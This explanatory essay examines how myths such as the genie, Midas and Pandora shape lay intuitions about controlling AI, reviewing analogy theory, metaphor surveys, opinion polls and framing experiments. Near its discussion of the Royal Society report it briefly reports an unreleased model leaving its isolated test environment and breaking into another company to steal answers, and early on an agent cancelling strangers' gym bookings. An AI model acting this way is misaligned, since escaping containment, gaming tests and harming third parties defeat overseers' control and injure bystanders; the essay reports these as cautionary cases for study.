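# How myth, folktale and fantasy shape public intuitions about controlling AI

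## The stories and what it means to reason from them

An AI agent is a program that acts on a user's behalf. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Raghavan and Schneier (2026) described one that got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. They called such agents genies because a genie grants a wish exactly as worded and the wisher regrets it.

People have reasoned about artificial intelligence (AI) from such stories since the early decades of the field. In 1964, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, compared learning machines to golems and wish-granting charms. The stories come from Greek myth (Midas, Pandora, Prometheus), scripture (the Tower of Babel), folktale and legend (the golem, the genies of the *Arabian Nights*, Faust) and literary fantasy, especially Tolkien's ring that corrupts its owners. Frampton (2026), in *Ignoring AI warning could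 be the death of us all*, compared AI to Pandora's box, and Walsh (2026), in *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, named the disasters that a careless prompt might cause after Midas. Most readers of such comparisons have no special knowledge of AI, so the quick judgements they form about the technology are lay intuitions. These tales mostly shape intuitions about control, meaning whether people can get an AI system to do what they want and what happens if they cannot.

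### Magic, gift or God

In all these stories the power is unexplained. A god gives Midas his touch, a rabbi wakes the golem with a holy word, and the genie comes with the lamp. Science fiction explains the power with science, or with something presented as science. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein studies chemistry and anatomy. The robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", are made in a factory, and the villains of the robot films run on computers.

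A reader of science fiction can ask whether anyone could build the technology in the story, and the answer changes as technology does. Nobody asks that about a magic lamp, so the tale is only about the relation between a person and a power that the person does not understand. The plots differ too. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report written with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, traces the story of a creation that rises against its makers from *Frankenstein* through *R.U.R.* to *The Terminator*. Berens, in *AIs are genies*, described the *Terminator* and *Matrix* films as alien-invasion stories, in which the AI has interests of its own, and proposed the genie as a better comparison. People who have the Terminator in mind will look for hostile intent in the machine, while those thinking of Midas will look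 at the instruction it was given.

The line between myth and science fiction is blurred. Shelley subtitled *Frankenstein* *The Modern Prometheus*. The Royal Society's history of intelligent machines opens with the golden attendants in Homer's *Iliad* and with Talos, the bronze guard of Crete. These are robots in all but name, but they belong with the myths because a god made them. Rumour credited the medieval scholar Roger Bacon with a bronze head that could answer any question, a story that could fit either category.

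Writers on AI mostly ignore the border between these kinds of story. Raghavan and Schneier grouped Frankenstein and the computer HAL with the genies. Campbell's *When the genie gets out* moved from the genie in its headline to HAL and then to Original Sin. Hale (2026), in *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'*, reported on US lawmakers who wanted AI rules before the midterm elections. An article in The Conversation (2026) treated Prometheus, *Frankenstein*, *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina* as one ancient myth about creations with a life of their own. Grouping the stories this way hides differences between them. Zeus punished Prometheus for stealing fire for human beings, but the fire did not take on a life of its own.

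### What "control" covers

The Royal Society's report grew out of four workshops held in 2017 and 2018 with more than 150 experts. A recurring theme was that how far people felt in control of AI strongly influenced whether they saw it as good or bad. One researcher had also examined a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles and found that control, or its loss, recurs in films about AI. The workshop findings are informed opinion more than measurement, and the subtitles are evidence about films rather than audiences. Still, the theme agrees with what members of the public had told the Society in an earlier dialogue on machine learning.

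"Control" is a baggy word, though, and the old stories pull apart several worries that it lumps together:

- Does the thing do what its user meant? Midas belongs here, as does the wish-granting genie. Their common motif (a story element that recurs across tales) is the wish that backfires through literal obedience, when a power carries out the words of an order against the evident intention behind them.
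- Can anyone stop it? The sorcerer's apprentice cannot halt his broom, and nobody can refill Pandora's jar.
- Can its holder be trusted? Tolkien's ring makes this the whole problem.
- What is the price? Faust gets what he bargained for, and then the bill comes.
- Should anyone have made it, or taken it, in the first place? Babel and Prometheus raise that one.

The problems in these stories need different remedies. Clearer instructions would have helped Midas, but they are no use against a corrupt ring-bearer. An off switch would have let the sorcerer's apprentice stop the broom, but it would not have cancelled Faust's debt. Oversight, meaning people's ability to see what a system does, judge it, and correct or stop it, addresses misread orders and runaway brooms, but only if the overseers are trustworthy.

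Schneier's writing shows how quickly a change of story changes the subject. In June 2026, three months before the genie comparison, the *Guardian* ran his column about a new AI model under the headline "we have opened the AI Pandora's box. What now?", which Riemens (2026) passed on to a mailing list in *The Anthropic 'Fable' saga proves*. Editors usually write the headlines, so the comparison to Pandora's box may not have been Schneier's choice. The genie story suggests taking more care over the next wish, while the Pandora story leaves little to ask except what to do now that the box is open.

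### How an analogy carries a conclusion

An analogy has a source, the familiar thing people reason from, and a target, the thing they reason about. In the textbook example from *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012), the source is household plumbing and the target is an electric circuit. When people reason from the tales, the source is a genie or a golem and the target is AI.

Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, distinguishes three stages of analogical reasoning. In retrieval, a new case (the target) reminds a person of an old one (the source). In mapping, the person lines up the parts of the two cases by the roles they play, then fills in whatever belongs to the matched pattern in the source but is missing from the target. This conclusion about the target is the carried-over inference. In evaluation, the person checks whether the match is consistent, whether the inference contradicts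 anything already known about the target, and whether it bears on the purpose at hand, though none of this guarantees that the inference is right.

Retrieval is the weak step in reasoning by analogy because it depends mostly on surface likeness. Gentner reports an experiment by Trench and Minervino with people who had seen popular films such as *Jurassic Park*. The participants read about a new situation with the same underlying structure as a scene from one of the films, and had to use an analogy to argue for a course of action. Seventy per cent used the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30 per cent when it did not. A chatbot that waits for commands and answers in sentences looks much like a genie. A sales bonus that tempts staff to invent customers may be closer in structure to what goes wrong with AI agents, but it probably comes to mind less often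 because it has no talking servant.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form of an argument from analogy. The source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too, or something like it. The philosopher Mary Hesse wrote such arguments out in two columns, one for each case. The rows show the similarities and differences between the cases, and each column shows how the features of one case are connected, in particular which cause which.

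One example of reasoning from a story is applying the saying "the genie is out of the bottle" to an open-weight model, an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy and run.

| Source: the genie | Target: the released model | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|
| A seal keeps the genie in the bottle | The developer keeps the parameters on its own computers | Yes |
| Someone breaks the seal | The developer posts the parameters online | Yes |
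| The genie is at large | Strangers run the model on their own machines | Yes |
| There is one genie | There are as many copies as people care to make | No |
| The genie is strong and does not want to go back | A file of parameters has no strength and wants nothing | No |
| *Nobody can put it back* | *Nobody can undo the release* | The carried-over inference |

In the left-hand column, nobody can put the genie back because it is strong and has a will of its own. A model file has neither, but a model released for download still can't be recalled, because every downloaded copy remains when the developer deletes the original. Someone who reasoned from the genie would therefore be right by luck. The same reasoning fails for a model that customers can reach only through the developer's own service. However powerful that model is, the developer can withdraw it at any time, unless a thief has copied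 it. The reason also matters for policy. Stronger containment would make sense if the problem were the model's strength, but because the problem is copying, the decision that counts is whether to release the model for download.

A source can also lack a counterpart for something important in the target. *Talking to Extraordinary Objects* (2026), a paper that recommends folktale objects as models for talking technology, concedes that Aladdin's lamp works only because a human-like genie is its slave, and that comparing a machine to a magic object can hide the human work behind the machine. The story also has no company that trained the genie, sells it or decides when to change it, so anyone who reasons from the genie alone may forget to ask about the company behind an AI system.

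### Text, adaptation and idiom

It also matters which genie people have in mind. One survey respondent in *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors people choose for AI, wrote that AI resembles "the genie in the bottle in Aladdin" and does as it is told whatever the consequences. But Aladdin's genie serves a lamp, and the sealed vessel comes from another tale in the *Arabian Nights*, in which a fisherman tricks the genie into going back inside. Aladdin's wishes don't backfire in the old text either. His trouble starts when a magician gets hold of the lamp and the genie serves the magician just as well, so the story is about who holds the power.

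The respondent was drawing on several layers of a story at once, not making a mistake about AI. The first layer is the text, in so far as the story has a settled one. The second is the popular adaptation, the film or children's book through which most people met the story. The third is the idiom it left in the language, which people use without thinking of any story. These layers can have opposite meanings. In business English, "the Midas touch" is a compliment, but in the myth the touch is a curse.

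The comparison with AI in Frampton's column rests on a disobeyed warning that was added to the Pandora myth after Hesiod. In the column, Hesiod tells how Zeus gave Pandora a box and ordered her never to open it, and how her curiosity ruined mankind. The moral for AI is to heed the warnings in time. In Hesiod's *Works and Days*, however, the box is a storage jar, nobody orders Pandora to leave it shut, and Zeus sends her as a punishment for the theft of fire.

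Going back to an older version of a story can change the conclusion. *When the flooding cannot be stopped* (De Backer, 2026) complained that Disney had made the sorcerer's apprentice charming and harmless. A year earlier, De Backer had read Goethe's ballad as a warning that the spirits would turn on those who summoned them, but the essay drew on a still older version and blamed the apprentice. The question shifted from whether anyone can stop AI to who would be willing to. This does not make the older text a better guide. Hesiod, for example, knew nothing about AI, so being faithful to his text does not make inferences about AI any sounder. Adaptations and idioms probably matter more for public opinion because they are what people remember.

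### Whether a story can count as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objects to reasoning from stories at all. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* (Nesov, Ravid and steven0461) traces the phrase in its title to a talk he gave in 2003. He made the full argument four years later in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007), where he criticized people who respond to any mention of advanced AI by bringing up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*.

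Yudkowsky's complaint is partly that stories have to entertain. Humanity's sudden and total extinction may be more likely than a heroic victory over robots, but it makes a poor film. He argues that correcting for this bias would not be enough, because a storyteller cannot express uncertainty. The storyteller must give the hero one particular weapon, and cannot give him a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability and a crowbar with 20 per cent.

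A deeper problem is that stories can lead people to consider a scenario without evidence for it. Yudkowsky counts evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds in favour of a hypothesis. A scenario as detailed as *The Matrix* might start at odds of about one to 2¹⁰⁰, so it would need 100 bits to reach even odds. After 98 bits the odds would be one to four, and seven more would bring them to thirty-two to one. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to make the scenario worth discussing. A film gets people to discuss it without that evidence. Viewers do not believe the film, but afterwards they treat it like a case from history, asking "didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?"

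The problem of selection applies in full to old tales like that of Midas, even though the examples given there all depict the future and nobody offers Midas as a forecast. A story about a king who remembers to exempt food from his wish for gold would be dull, so we can learn very little about how often wishes go wrong from the number of tales in which they do. Raghavan and Schneier rely on that number when they write that the same warning turns up in every culture over thousands of years. Such recurrence is not evidence about software, though it may well be evidence about people, who have long had trouble telling servants, soldiers and officials what they really want.

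The best-known reply, Wei Dai's *fictional evidence vs fictional insight* (2010), grants most of this but distinguishes evidence from insight. A perfect reasoner who had already considered every hypothesis would learn nothing from a novel, but real people overlook possibilities, and a story can draw their attention to one that deserved some probability all along. One commenter objected that serious analysis should supply those hypotheses. Another agreed but pointed out that most readers would have waited a long time for the studies. *Learning from counterfactuals* adds that imagined disasters can teach people how they react to danger. Analogies can similarly suggest hypotheses in science. Darwin thought that the analogy with animal breeding made natural selection probable only in "some very slight degree", but that was reason enough to investigate. Stories can also provide vivid examples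 that make established points easy to remember.

Yudkowsky and Wei Dai leave open whether anyone can take the hypothesis from a story without also taking the rest of it. Each tale comes with a frame, which stresses some features of an issue and so suggests what the problem is and what to do about it. Yudkowsky warns that when people start from *The Matrix*, they discuss who will win and overlook the variety of minds that engineers might build. The Royal Society's report lists the possible harms of a bad frame, including misdirected research money and rules for dangers that never come. But it also notes that some of those involved in the history of nuclear power thought public fear had helped to build a culture of safety.

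The report placed much of what the stories dealt with "decades if not centuries away", a judgement that has not held up well. Eight years later, Raghavan and Schneier described an unreleased OpenAI model that left its isolated environment during a hacking test in July 2026 and broke into another company to steal the answers.

Stories, then, can suggest conclusions about AI, but the support for those conclusions has to come from elsewhere. The test for each story is whether AI has a counterpart to the feature of the tale on which the inference depends. Hesse's columns already suggest this test, since a conclusion carries over only if whatever produces it in the source is also at work in the target. The philosopher John Norton goes further. As Bartha (2020) explains in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, Norton holds that no general template separates good analogies from bad ones, and that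 each sound inference depends on some particular fact about the cases compared.

An inference that fails the test may still be true, as with the genie and the downloaded model, but the tale doesn't support it. To pass, the inference needs facts about how AI systems behave or, if the tale is about the ring-bearer rather than the ring, facts about the people and companies that own those systems.

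## What people say AI is like

When a survey asks people what AI is like, most choose something more ordinary than the genies and Pandora's box that columnists write about. *From tools to thieves*, a study by researchers at Stanford University and the company BetterUp, surveyed about a thousand US adults a month in twelve of the months between May 2023 and August 2024. Participants gave what they thought was the best metaphor for how AI works by completing a sentence that began "AI is like". The researchers told them that accuracy mattered less than how they were thinking about AI. After discarding 276 answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's own, the researchers had 11,790 left.

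A language model converted each answer into a string of numbers representing its meaning, and a second program grouped the answers whose numbers were similar. The researchers then merged the 50 groups into 20 by hand and named them. About one answer in ten fitted none of the 20.

Tools, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife, made up 10 per cent of the answers, and brains another 10 per cent. Search engines came next at 9 per cent. Robots, a few of them from films like *The Terminator*, made up 8 per cent. The group the researchers called "genie", which also includes wizards and fortune-tellers, made up 4 per cent (498 answers). Gods made up 1 per cent (141 answers), as did other figures from folklore, such as fairy godmothers, devils and a golem (78 answers). Together, these magical and mythical beings made up about 6 per cent of the answers.

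That figure could be too high or too low. It may be too high because it includes fortune-tellers, who don't grant wishes, and the researchers don't report how many of the 498 people wrote "genie". It may be too low because the program sorted answers by similarity of meaning, which put some folktales in other groups. The magic mirror from *Snow White* was grouped with mirrors, and a tree of knowledge with plants. Even if the true share were double, these stories would still make up a minority of the answers.

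### The genie without the catch

The researchers found that people who compared AI to a genie were mostly describing the range of things it can do, which seemed magical to them, rather than warning that wishes backfire. One participant compared AI to magic because it carries out requests fast and usually gets them right. Another pictured a wizard in a vast library of spells. The fairy godmother comparisons in the folklore group are even more favorable. One participant wrote that the fairy godmother "grants all your wishes when you just ask", and none of the published examples mentions that Cinderella's coach turns back into a pumpkin at midnight.

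This finding rests on the researchers' reading, since they did not count how many answers mentioned a wish going wrong. They also used a program to score every answer for warmth. The genie group scored as warm on average, but the scoring was crude and rated even "It grinds my gears" as warm. Some participants did see the danger. One chose the genie because it can create both good and bad things, and the respondent who said that Aladdin's genie obeys whatever the consequences recognized the problem of literal obedience. The person who proposed the golem went furthest, predicting that "it will inevitably turn on its creator and destroy them", although the same person also wrote that a golem has no will of its own.

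Columnists and the public can draw different lessons from the same source. Raghavan and Schneier infer from the genie that users should be careful what they ask for. Most of these participants seem to have inferred that they could ask for nearly anything, which is closer to the old tale of Aladdin, where the wishes work.

The date of the survey may explain part of the difference. In 2023 and 2024 most people knew AI as a chatbot, and when they worded a request badly, they usually just had to try again. An agent that cancels strangers' gym bookings is more like a wish that backfires, so the same survey might find more people today comparing AI to a genie as a warning. The wording of the question matters too, because someone who is afraid of AI may reasonably answer "like a search engine" when asked how it works.

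Participants then rated how much they trusted AI to be accurate, safe and good for most people. They also said how willing they were to rely on its information, depend on its decisions and share their feelings with it. The table shows the difference in points associated with each comparison, adjusted for age, gender, race, how often the person used AI, and how warm, competent and human-like their answer made AI sound.

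| Comparison | Share of answers | Trust (scale of 1 to 5) | Willingness to use (scale of 1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | no clear link | no clear link |
| Brain | 10% | +0.15 | +0.23 |
| Genie, wizard, fortune-teller | 4% | no clear link | −0.15 |
| God | 1% | +0.16 | +0.40 |
| Other folklore | 1% | no clear link | no clear link |
| Thief | 0.5% | −0.60 | −0.69 |

People who called AI a god trusted it a little more than others did and were noticeably more willing to use it. Their answers were mainly about knowledge ("It knows everything"), although one participant used "Godlike" to describe a threat second only to nuclear weapons. The god comparison also became more common during the survey, but that trend is based on only 141 answers over twelve months, or about a dozen a month.

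The researchers worry that comparing AI to a genie or a god makes people rely on it too much, and would prefer them to think of it as a tool. In their data, comparing AI to a god was linked to greater trust, but comparing it to a genie had no link with trust and was linked to slightly less willingness to use AI. None of the links is strong. All twenty comparisons together explained only 3 per cent of the variation in trust beyond what age, gender, race and use of AI already explained. The data also don't show that a comparison changes anyone's attitude, since someone who has had good results from a chatbot may both trust it and call it godlike for that reason.

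### "Pandora's box" as a researchers' label

Fear of what AI might do appeared more often in an earlier survey with a broader question. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) asked 1,936 US adults in March 2020 what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Of these, 48 per cent gave a general answer such as "robots" or "computer". The researchers put 13 per cent under "Pandora's box", 11 per cent under science fiction and 9 per cent under social progress.

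"Pandora's box" was the researchers' name for a category of answers, so the figure of one American in eight doesn't measure how many people think of the Greek myth when AI comes up. The researchers took the name from the communication scholar Matthew Nisbet, who uses it for any storyline in which a technology gets out of control or has catastrophic effects. Two coders read the answers and decided which ones belonged in the category. The kinds of answer the researchers list under it are all fears, and none refers to Pandora.

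Most of those fears have little to do with a box that nobody can close. Of the 260 answers under the label, 56 were about AI taking over or the world ending, 39 about surveillance, 38 about lost jobs and 32 about uncertainty. Another 37 amounted to saying that AI is scary. Governments and employers use AI to watch people and replace workers, so the answers about surveillance and jobs are closer to the question of whether AI's holder can be trusted. The 56 people who mentioned a takeover or the end of the world were 3 per cent of the whole sample. People who answered "Skynet", the computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, probably had the same thing in mind, but adding all 35 people who named those films still keeps the share below 5 per cent.

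Brewer and colleagues call such answers "frames in mind", the frames people use when they describe an issue in their own words. They also looked at where these frames might have come from. In 114 news stories about AI from March to October 2020, the progress frame was more common than the Pandora's box frame, by 55 per cent to 33 per cent. Among the public, the Pandora's box frame was more common. Still, people who followed technology news more closely were more likely to use either frame, while watching science fiction predicted neither.

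On a five-point scale of support for AI, people who gave a Pandora's box answer scored about a quarter of a point lower than others with similar backgrounds and habits, and people who spoke of progress scored about 0.4 points higher. Those who named a film or other science fiction scored no differently from anyone else. Naming a harm was therefore a sign of opposing AI, but thinking of a frightening story was not in itself. Answers typed into a single text box, many of them one word long, can't show much about how people reason, but this result should make us wary of treating every mention of the Terminator or a genie as an opinion about policy.

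### Magic and the wish for oversight

Few people mention a genie, but AI can seem magical even to someone who has no particular tale in mind. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, ran seven studies on how this feeling relates to knowledge of AI. They found that people who know less about AI tend to be keener to use it. Most people they polled expected the reverse, as did all 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company, who said they would aim new AI products at the better informed.

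In the study that introduced the idea of magic, 1,006 US adults, recruited to match the population, took a test of 25 factual questions about AI. They then rated seven statements, such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and said whether they would rather have a human or an AI do each of five tasks, including inventing a recipe and training new employees. People who got ten fewer questions right rated AI about 0.9 points more magical on a seven-point scale and leaned about one point further towards the AI for the tasks. The researchers say that the sense of magic explains the preference, but they estimate that it accounts for only between a tenth and a third of the link between lower scores and leaning towards AI.

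Another study, of 1,000 people recruited online, also asked about fear and awe. Those who scored lower on a knowledge test again found AI more magical and felt more awe. They also thought it less capable and were more afraid that it would turn against humans or make them obsolete. Despite their greater fear, they were slightly more open to AI products than the people who scored higher.

In the last study, 1,006 members of a market-research panel considered one of two lists of tasks. The first had tasks that seem to need a human quality, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet, and the second had tasks that don't, such as checking the outlet's sources. People who knew less about AI were keener than others to hand over the tasks on the first list, but less keen to hand over those on the second. Tully and colleagues compare this to a magic trick. A machine that seems to hold opinions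 astonishes people until they learn how it works.

"Magic" in these studies therefore means unexplained power, as it does in the old tales. None of the seven statements mentions wishes, bargains or anything owed in return. Like the answers about genies, they cover how impressive AI is but not what might go wrong.

None of the seven studies examined how this feeling affects people's desire for oversight, so the question remains open. Awe might weaken that desire, because people who see wizardry do not see a process with steps that somebody could inspect, and so may not think to ask for inspection. But the people who knew least were also the most afraid, and fear is a good reason to want someone in charge. People can also be keen to use something and still want it watched, just as regular fliers can be glad that governments inspect aircraft.

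Seeing AI as magic probably weakens people's ability to oversee it more than their desire to. Someone who has no idea how a chatbot produces an answer has fewer ways to notice when the answer is wrong, even if they want to check it.

Tully and colleagues suggest that firms selling to people who know little about AI may benefit from promoting "an aura of magic". They warn that explaining the technology could make it less appealing, but add that this does not justify exploiting anyone. *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), a summary from the journal's publisher, the American Marketing Association, includes the concern that talk of magic leads customers to overestimate what AI can do. The studies offer little support for that concern, since the people who found AI most magical tended to have low AI literacy scores, and low scorers thought AI less capable. The marketing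 advice is more worrying for oversight, because it gives firms a commercial reason not to explain their products.

This evidence is correlational. The researchers measured what people knew about AI but did not teach them anything, so we don't yet know whether a course on AI would make it seem less magical. They predict that people will become less receptive to AI as they learn more about it. Gallup polling (2026) loosely fits this prediction. Familiarity with AI has risen in every age group, and so have negative views. Among adults under 30, 47 per cent now think AI does more harm than good, up from 36 per cent a year earlier. However, people can be familiar with AI without doing well on a test of AI knowledge, and young adults have adopted the technology even as their opinion of it has worsened.

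### What polls can tell about fear

Pollsters have asked about control directly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents a survey of 2,140 US adults from late September by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Of the respondents, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A similar share said the same of protecting workers, but only about half said it of promoting innovation.

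The worry about speed does not depend on one pollster's wording. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey that let people say they were not sure. Sixteen per cent did, and 63 per cent still chose "too quickly". Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that asked about AI in different ways and found more negative than positive views in every one. The wording did change the size of the gap. When Pew offered a middle answer in June, 37 per cent said they were equally concerned and excited, 52 per cent were more concerned and 9 per cent were more excited.

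Eight in ten people said human control should be important to the government, but the question didn't measure how much they fear AI. People could agree without giving anything up. "Human control" can also cover almost any of the worries in the old stories, so people with quite different worries would give the same answer.

These eight in ten also can't be compared directly with the 3 per cent who mentioned a takeover or the end of the world in 2020. People in the earlier survey said the first thing that came to mind, while those in the later one rated a concern that was read to them. Far more people will agree with a concern than will think of it unprompted, so although worry has probably grown, the gap between the two figures isn't evidence that it has grown sharply.

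Polls like these cannot show where a fear came from, and there are many possible explanations besides old stories. Ortutay and Sanders mention that leaders of AI companies have themselves called for a slowdown, and that data centres have become an issue in election campaigns. They also describe two people whose opinions can be explained without myth. A truck driver in Minnesota told them that he expected self-driving trucks to take his job, and a science teacher in Utah was frustrated that the president opposed regulating AI companies.

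In the 2020 survey, Republicans were slightly less favourable to AI than Democrats with similar backgrounds, as in earlier polls. By September 2026 the parties had changed places. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans. Labow reports a similar split on speed, with 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans saying "too fast". The questions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain, but the direction is clear enough. The myths and fairy tales that voters heard as children did not change in those six years, so something more recent must have moved the parties. An obvious possible cause is a Republican president who resists slowing AI down.

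That argument covers only the change, so the stories might still contribute to the worry that both parties share, or supply the words people use to express it. A poll can't test this because nearly everyone in the United States has heard of genies and Pandora's box, so there is no comparison group. Asking people for their reasons doesn't settle the matter either because, as Brewer and colleagues say of their own respondents, the frame someone mentions may be the reason for their opinion or a justification found afterwards. To separate the two, researchers have to run an experiment that randomly assigns who gets the story.

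## Whether a metaphor or a story changes opinion

Researchers have run experiments to test whether single metaphors, one-sentence frames, and whole novels and films change opinion. Few of them set out to study myths, and many were not studying AI, so what their results imply about the old stories depends on how stories affect people. There are at least four accounts of how stories do this, and they make different predictions.

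The simplest explanation of how a metaphor could change opinion is that it brings some considerations to mind and leaves out others. Someone who has just read that AI is a Pandora's box will be thinking of dangers when a pollster calls. If this is right, a single sentence should be enough to produce a framing effect, meaning a difference in opinion caused only by how an issue is presented. Hearing the opposite frame as well should weaken the effect, and a plain warning should work as well as the metaphor.

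People may also draw inferences about AI from whatever a metaphor compares it to. If so, two equally frightening metaphors, such as Pandora's jar and the careless wish, should lead them to recommend different remedies.

Stories may also change opinion by absorbing the reader. The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock argued in 2000 that people who lose themselves in a story, a state they called "transportation", dispute it less and finish with beliefs closer to those it implies. If so, a full tale should change opinion much more than a headline that mentions a genie, especially among people who identify with the hero.

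The slowest route is cultivation, the communication scholar George Gerbner's theory that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to see the world as television shows it. If the old stories work like that, hearing one again should change almost nothing, because most adults have known them since childhood. A ten-minute experiment could therefore find no effect even if the stories had shaped everyone who took part.

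### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known test of whether people draw inferences from metaphors is about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) first asked 28 people what a city should do about a real virus or a real wild beast. Those who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading, while those who imagined a beast wanted to catch it and kill or cage it.

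Researchers gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half the students read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it. The crime figures were the same in both versions. When asked what Addison should do, the "beast" readers leaned more towards catching and jailing criminals, and the "virus" readers more towards reducing poverty and improving schools. The effect reappeared in a second experiment whose two reports differed by only one word.

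Two further results suggested that people were reasoning from the metaphor and not just reacting to a word. In one experiment, participants thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that contained neither word, and the difference disappeared. In another pair of experiments, participants chose which aspect of the problem to investigate. The metaphor influenced their choice when it came in the first sentence of the report but not when it came in the last. The researchers concluded that an early metaphor gives readers a structure for organizing the facts that follow.

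Most of these participants had to come up with their own answers, so the metaphor might only have made some answers easier to think of. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, therefore had 939 people choose from a list of four or five policies. Forty-two per cent of "beast" readers put an enforcement policy first, such as longer prison sentences, compared with 31 per cent of "virus" readers. When they asked one group which part of the report had influenced them, only 3 per cent pointed to the metaphor. About half the people in the other groups could not remember the metaphor, but it had swayed them as much as everyone else. If that is right, a columnist who compares AI to a genie could influence readers who have forgotten the comparison.

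The 2011 paper also said that a single metaphor could produce larger differences of opinion than those between Democrats and Republicans. The 2013 figures don't support this. Enforcement was the first choice of 55 per cent of Republicans and 32 per cent of Democrats, a gap twice as wide as the one between the metaphors. The metaphor didn't seem to have any effect on Republicans, although there were only 155 of them. Metaphors may have little effect on people who already have a settled view of crime.

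A difference between people's responses to two metaphors can't show which metaphor changed anyone's mind. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) added a version of the crime report that began "Crime is a problem". Because the rest of the report contained other metaphors that suited a sick body or an animal attack, such as "succumbed" and "defense systems", they also wrote versions without them. In the first two of their four experiments, they asked people about policy before and after reading the report.

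The metaphor made no difference in any of the four experiments, but reading about crime increased support for enforcement. The researchers scored each person's top two policies from 0 (both reform) to 2 (both enforcement). The average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 among Dutch participants and from 0.75 to 1.15 among Americans, whichever word the report used. The first three experiments had about 250 people each, which gave them only about a one in four chance of detecting a small effect. The fourth had 1,026, which the researchers calculated was enough to detect one.

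Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), tracing the disagreement to one policy on the list, neighbourhood watch schemes. Both teams had counted these as enforcement because 35 people had once given them an average rating of 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement). When 242 people rated them in 2014, the average was 37, so the researchers moved the schemes to the reform side and reanalysed part of Steen's fourth experiment together with a new one of their own. With the new coding, 34 per cent of "beast" readers and 30 per cent of "virus" readers chose enforcement, whereas the old coding had made "beast" readers seem less likely than "virus" readers to choose it.

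The new ratings are a good reason for the change, but nearly the whole result depends on it. In the published counts for those 876 people, 32 per cent of "virus" readers chose neighbourhood watch, compared with 20 per cent of "beast" readers. Among people who chose any other policy, 43 per cent preferred enforcement in both groups.

The last experiment in the reply avoided the problem by offering only two policies, more street patrols or better schooling. Among "beast" readers, 61 per cent chose patrols, compared with 53 per cent of "virus" readers. If the metaphor had no effect, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in twenty-five. A small effect therefore seems more likely than none, but it is fragile, and the estimates have fallen from 11 percentage points to between 4 and 8.

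Thibodeau and Boroditsky also objected to the comparison with "Crime is a problem", because changing the noun removes the metaphor but also changes how vivid and severe the sentence sounds. Anyone who tests whether the old stories change opinion will face the same difficulty. A warning that AI is a genie differs in many ways from a warning that AI may follow instructions too literally, so if readers respond differently to the two, the genie may not be the reason.

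### The average effect of a metaphor

Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, combined 91 studies with 34,783 participants. Each study compared a political message that used a metaphor with one that did not. This requirement excluded the 2011 crime experiments. The average effect was a Cohen's d of 0.11, meaning that the group averages differed by 0.11 standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

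The researchers separated metaphors in the words from metaphors in the concept. A journalist who writes that the euro is "under fire" uses a metaphor in the words. An election report that is all about who is ahead uses a metaphor in the concept, because it treats the election as a race even if the word "race" never appears.

| Kind of metaphor | Studies | Overall effect (d) | Effect on beliefs | Effect on attitudes |
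|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the words | 55 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| In the concept | 36 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Both kinds together | 91 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

A headline that calls AI a genie uses a metaphor in its wording. An article that describes AI throughout as a power somebody has let loose uses a conceptual metaphor, even if it never mentions a genie. These averages suggest that the article would change more minds than the headline. But messages with conceptual metaphors also tend to differ in content. For example, a report about who is winning an election has less room to cover what the candidates would do. Part of the 0.22 average may therefore come from what readers learned rather than from the metaphor.

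The difference between beliefs and attitudes matters for AI too. Beliefs here include how serious a threat is and who is to blame, while attitudes include which policy a person prefers. A story might therefore persuade someone that AI is dangerous without changing what they want the government to do about it. But the figures for beliefs come from only 23 studies and are much less certain than the others. Neither kind of metaphor had a clear effect on what people intended to do.

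Two findings give reason to expect even smaller effects for AI. Metaphors in concept had about half as much effect on topics in science and education (0.11) as on other topics (0.23). Journal studies also found larger effects than dissertations and conference papers did (0.13 versus 0.05). This difference could be due to chance, but it would also appear if journals were more likely to publish striking results. The researchers' other checks for this bias had mixed results.

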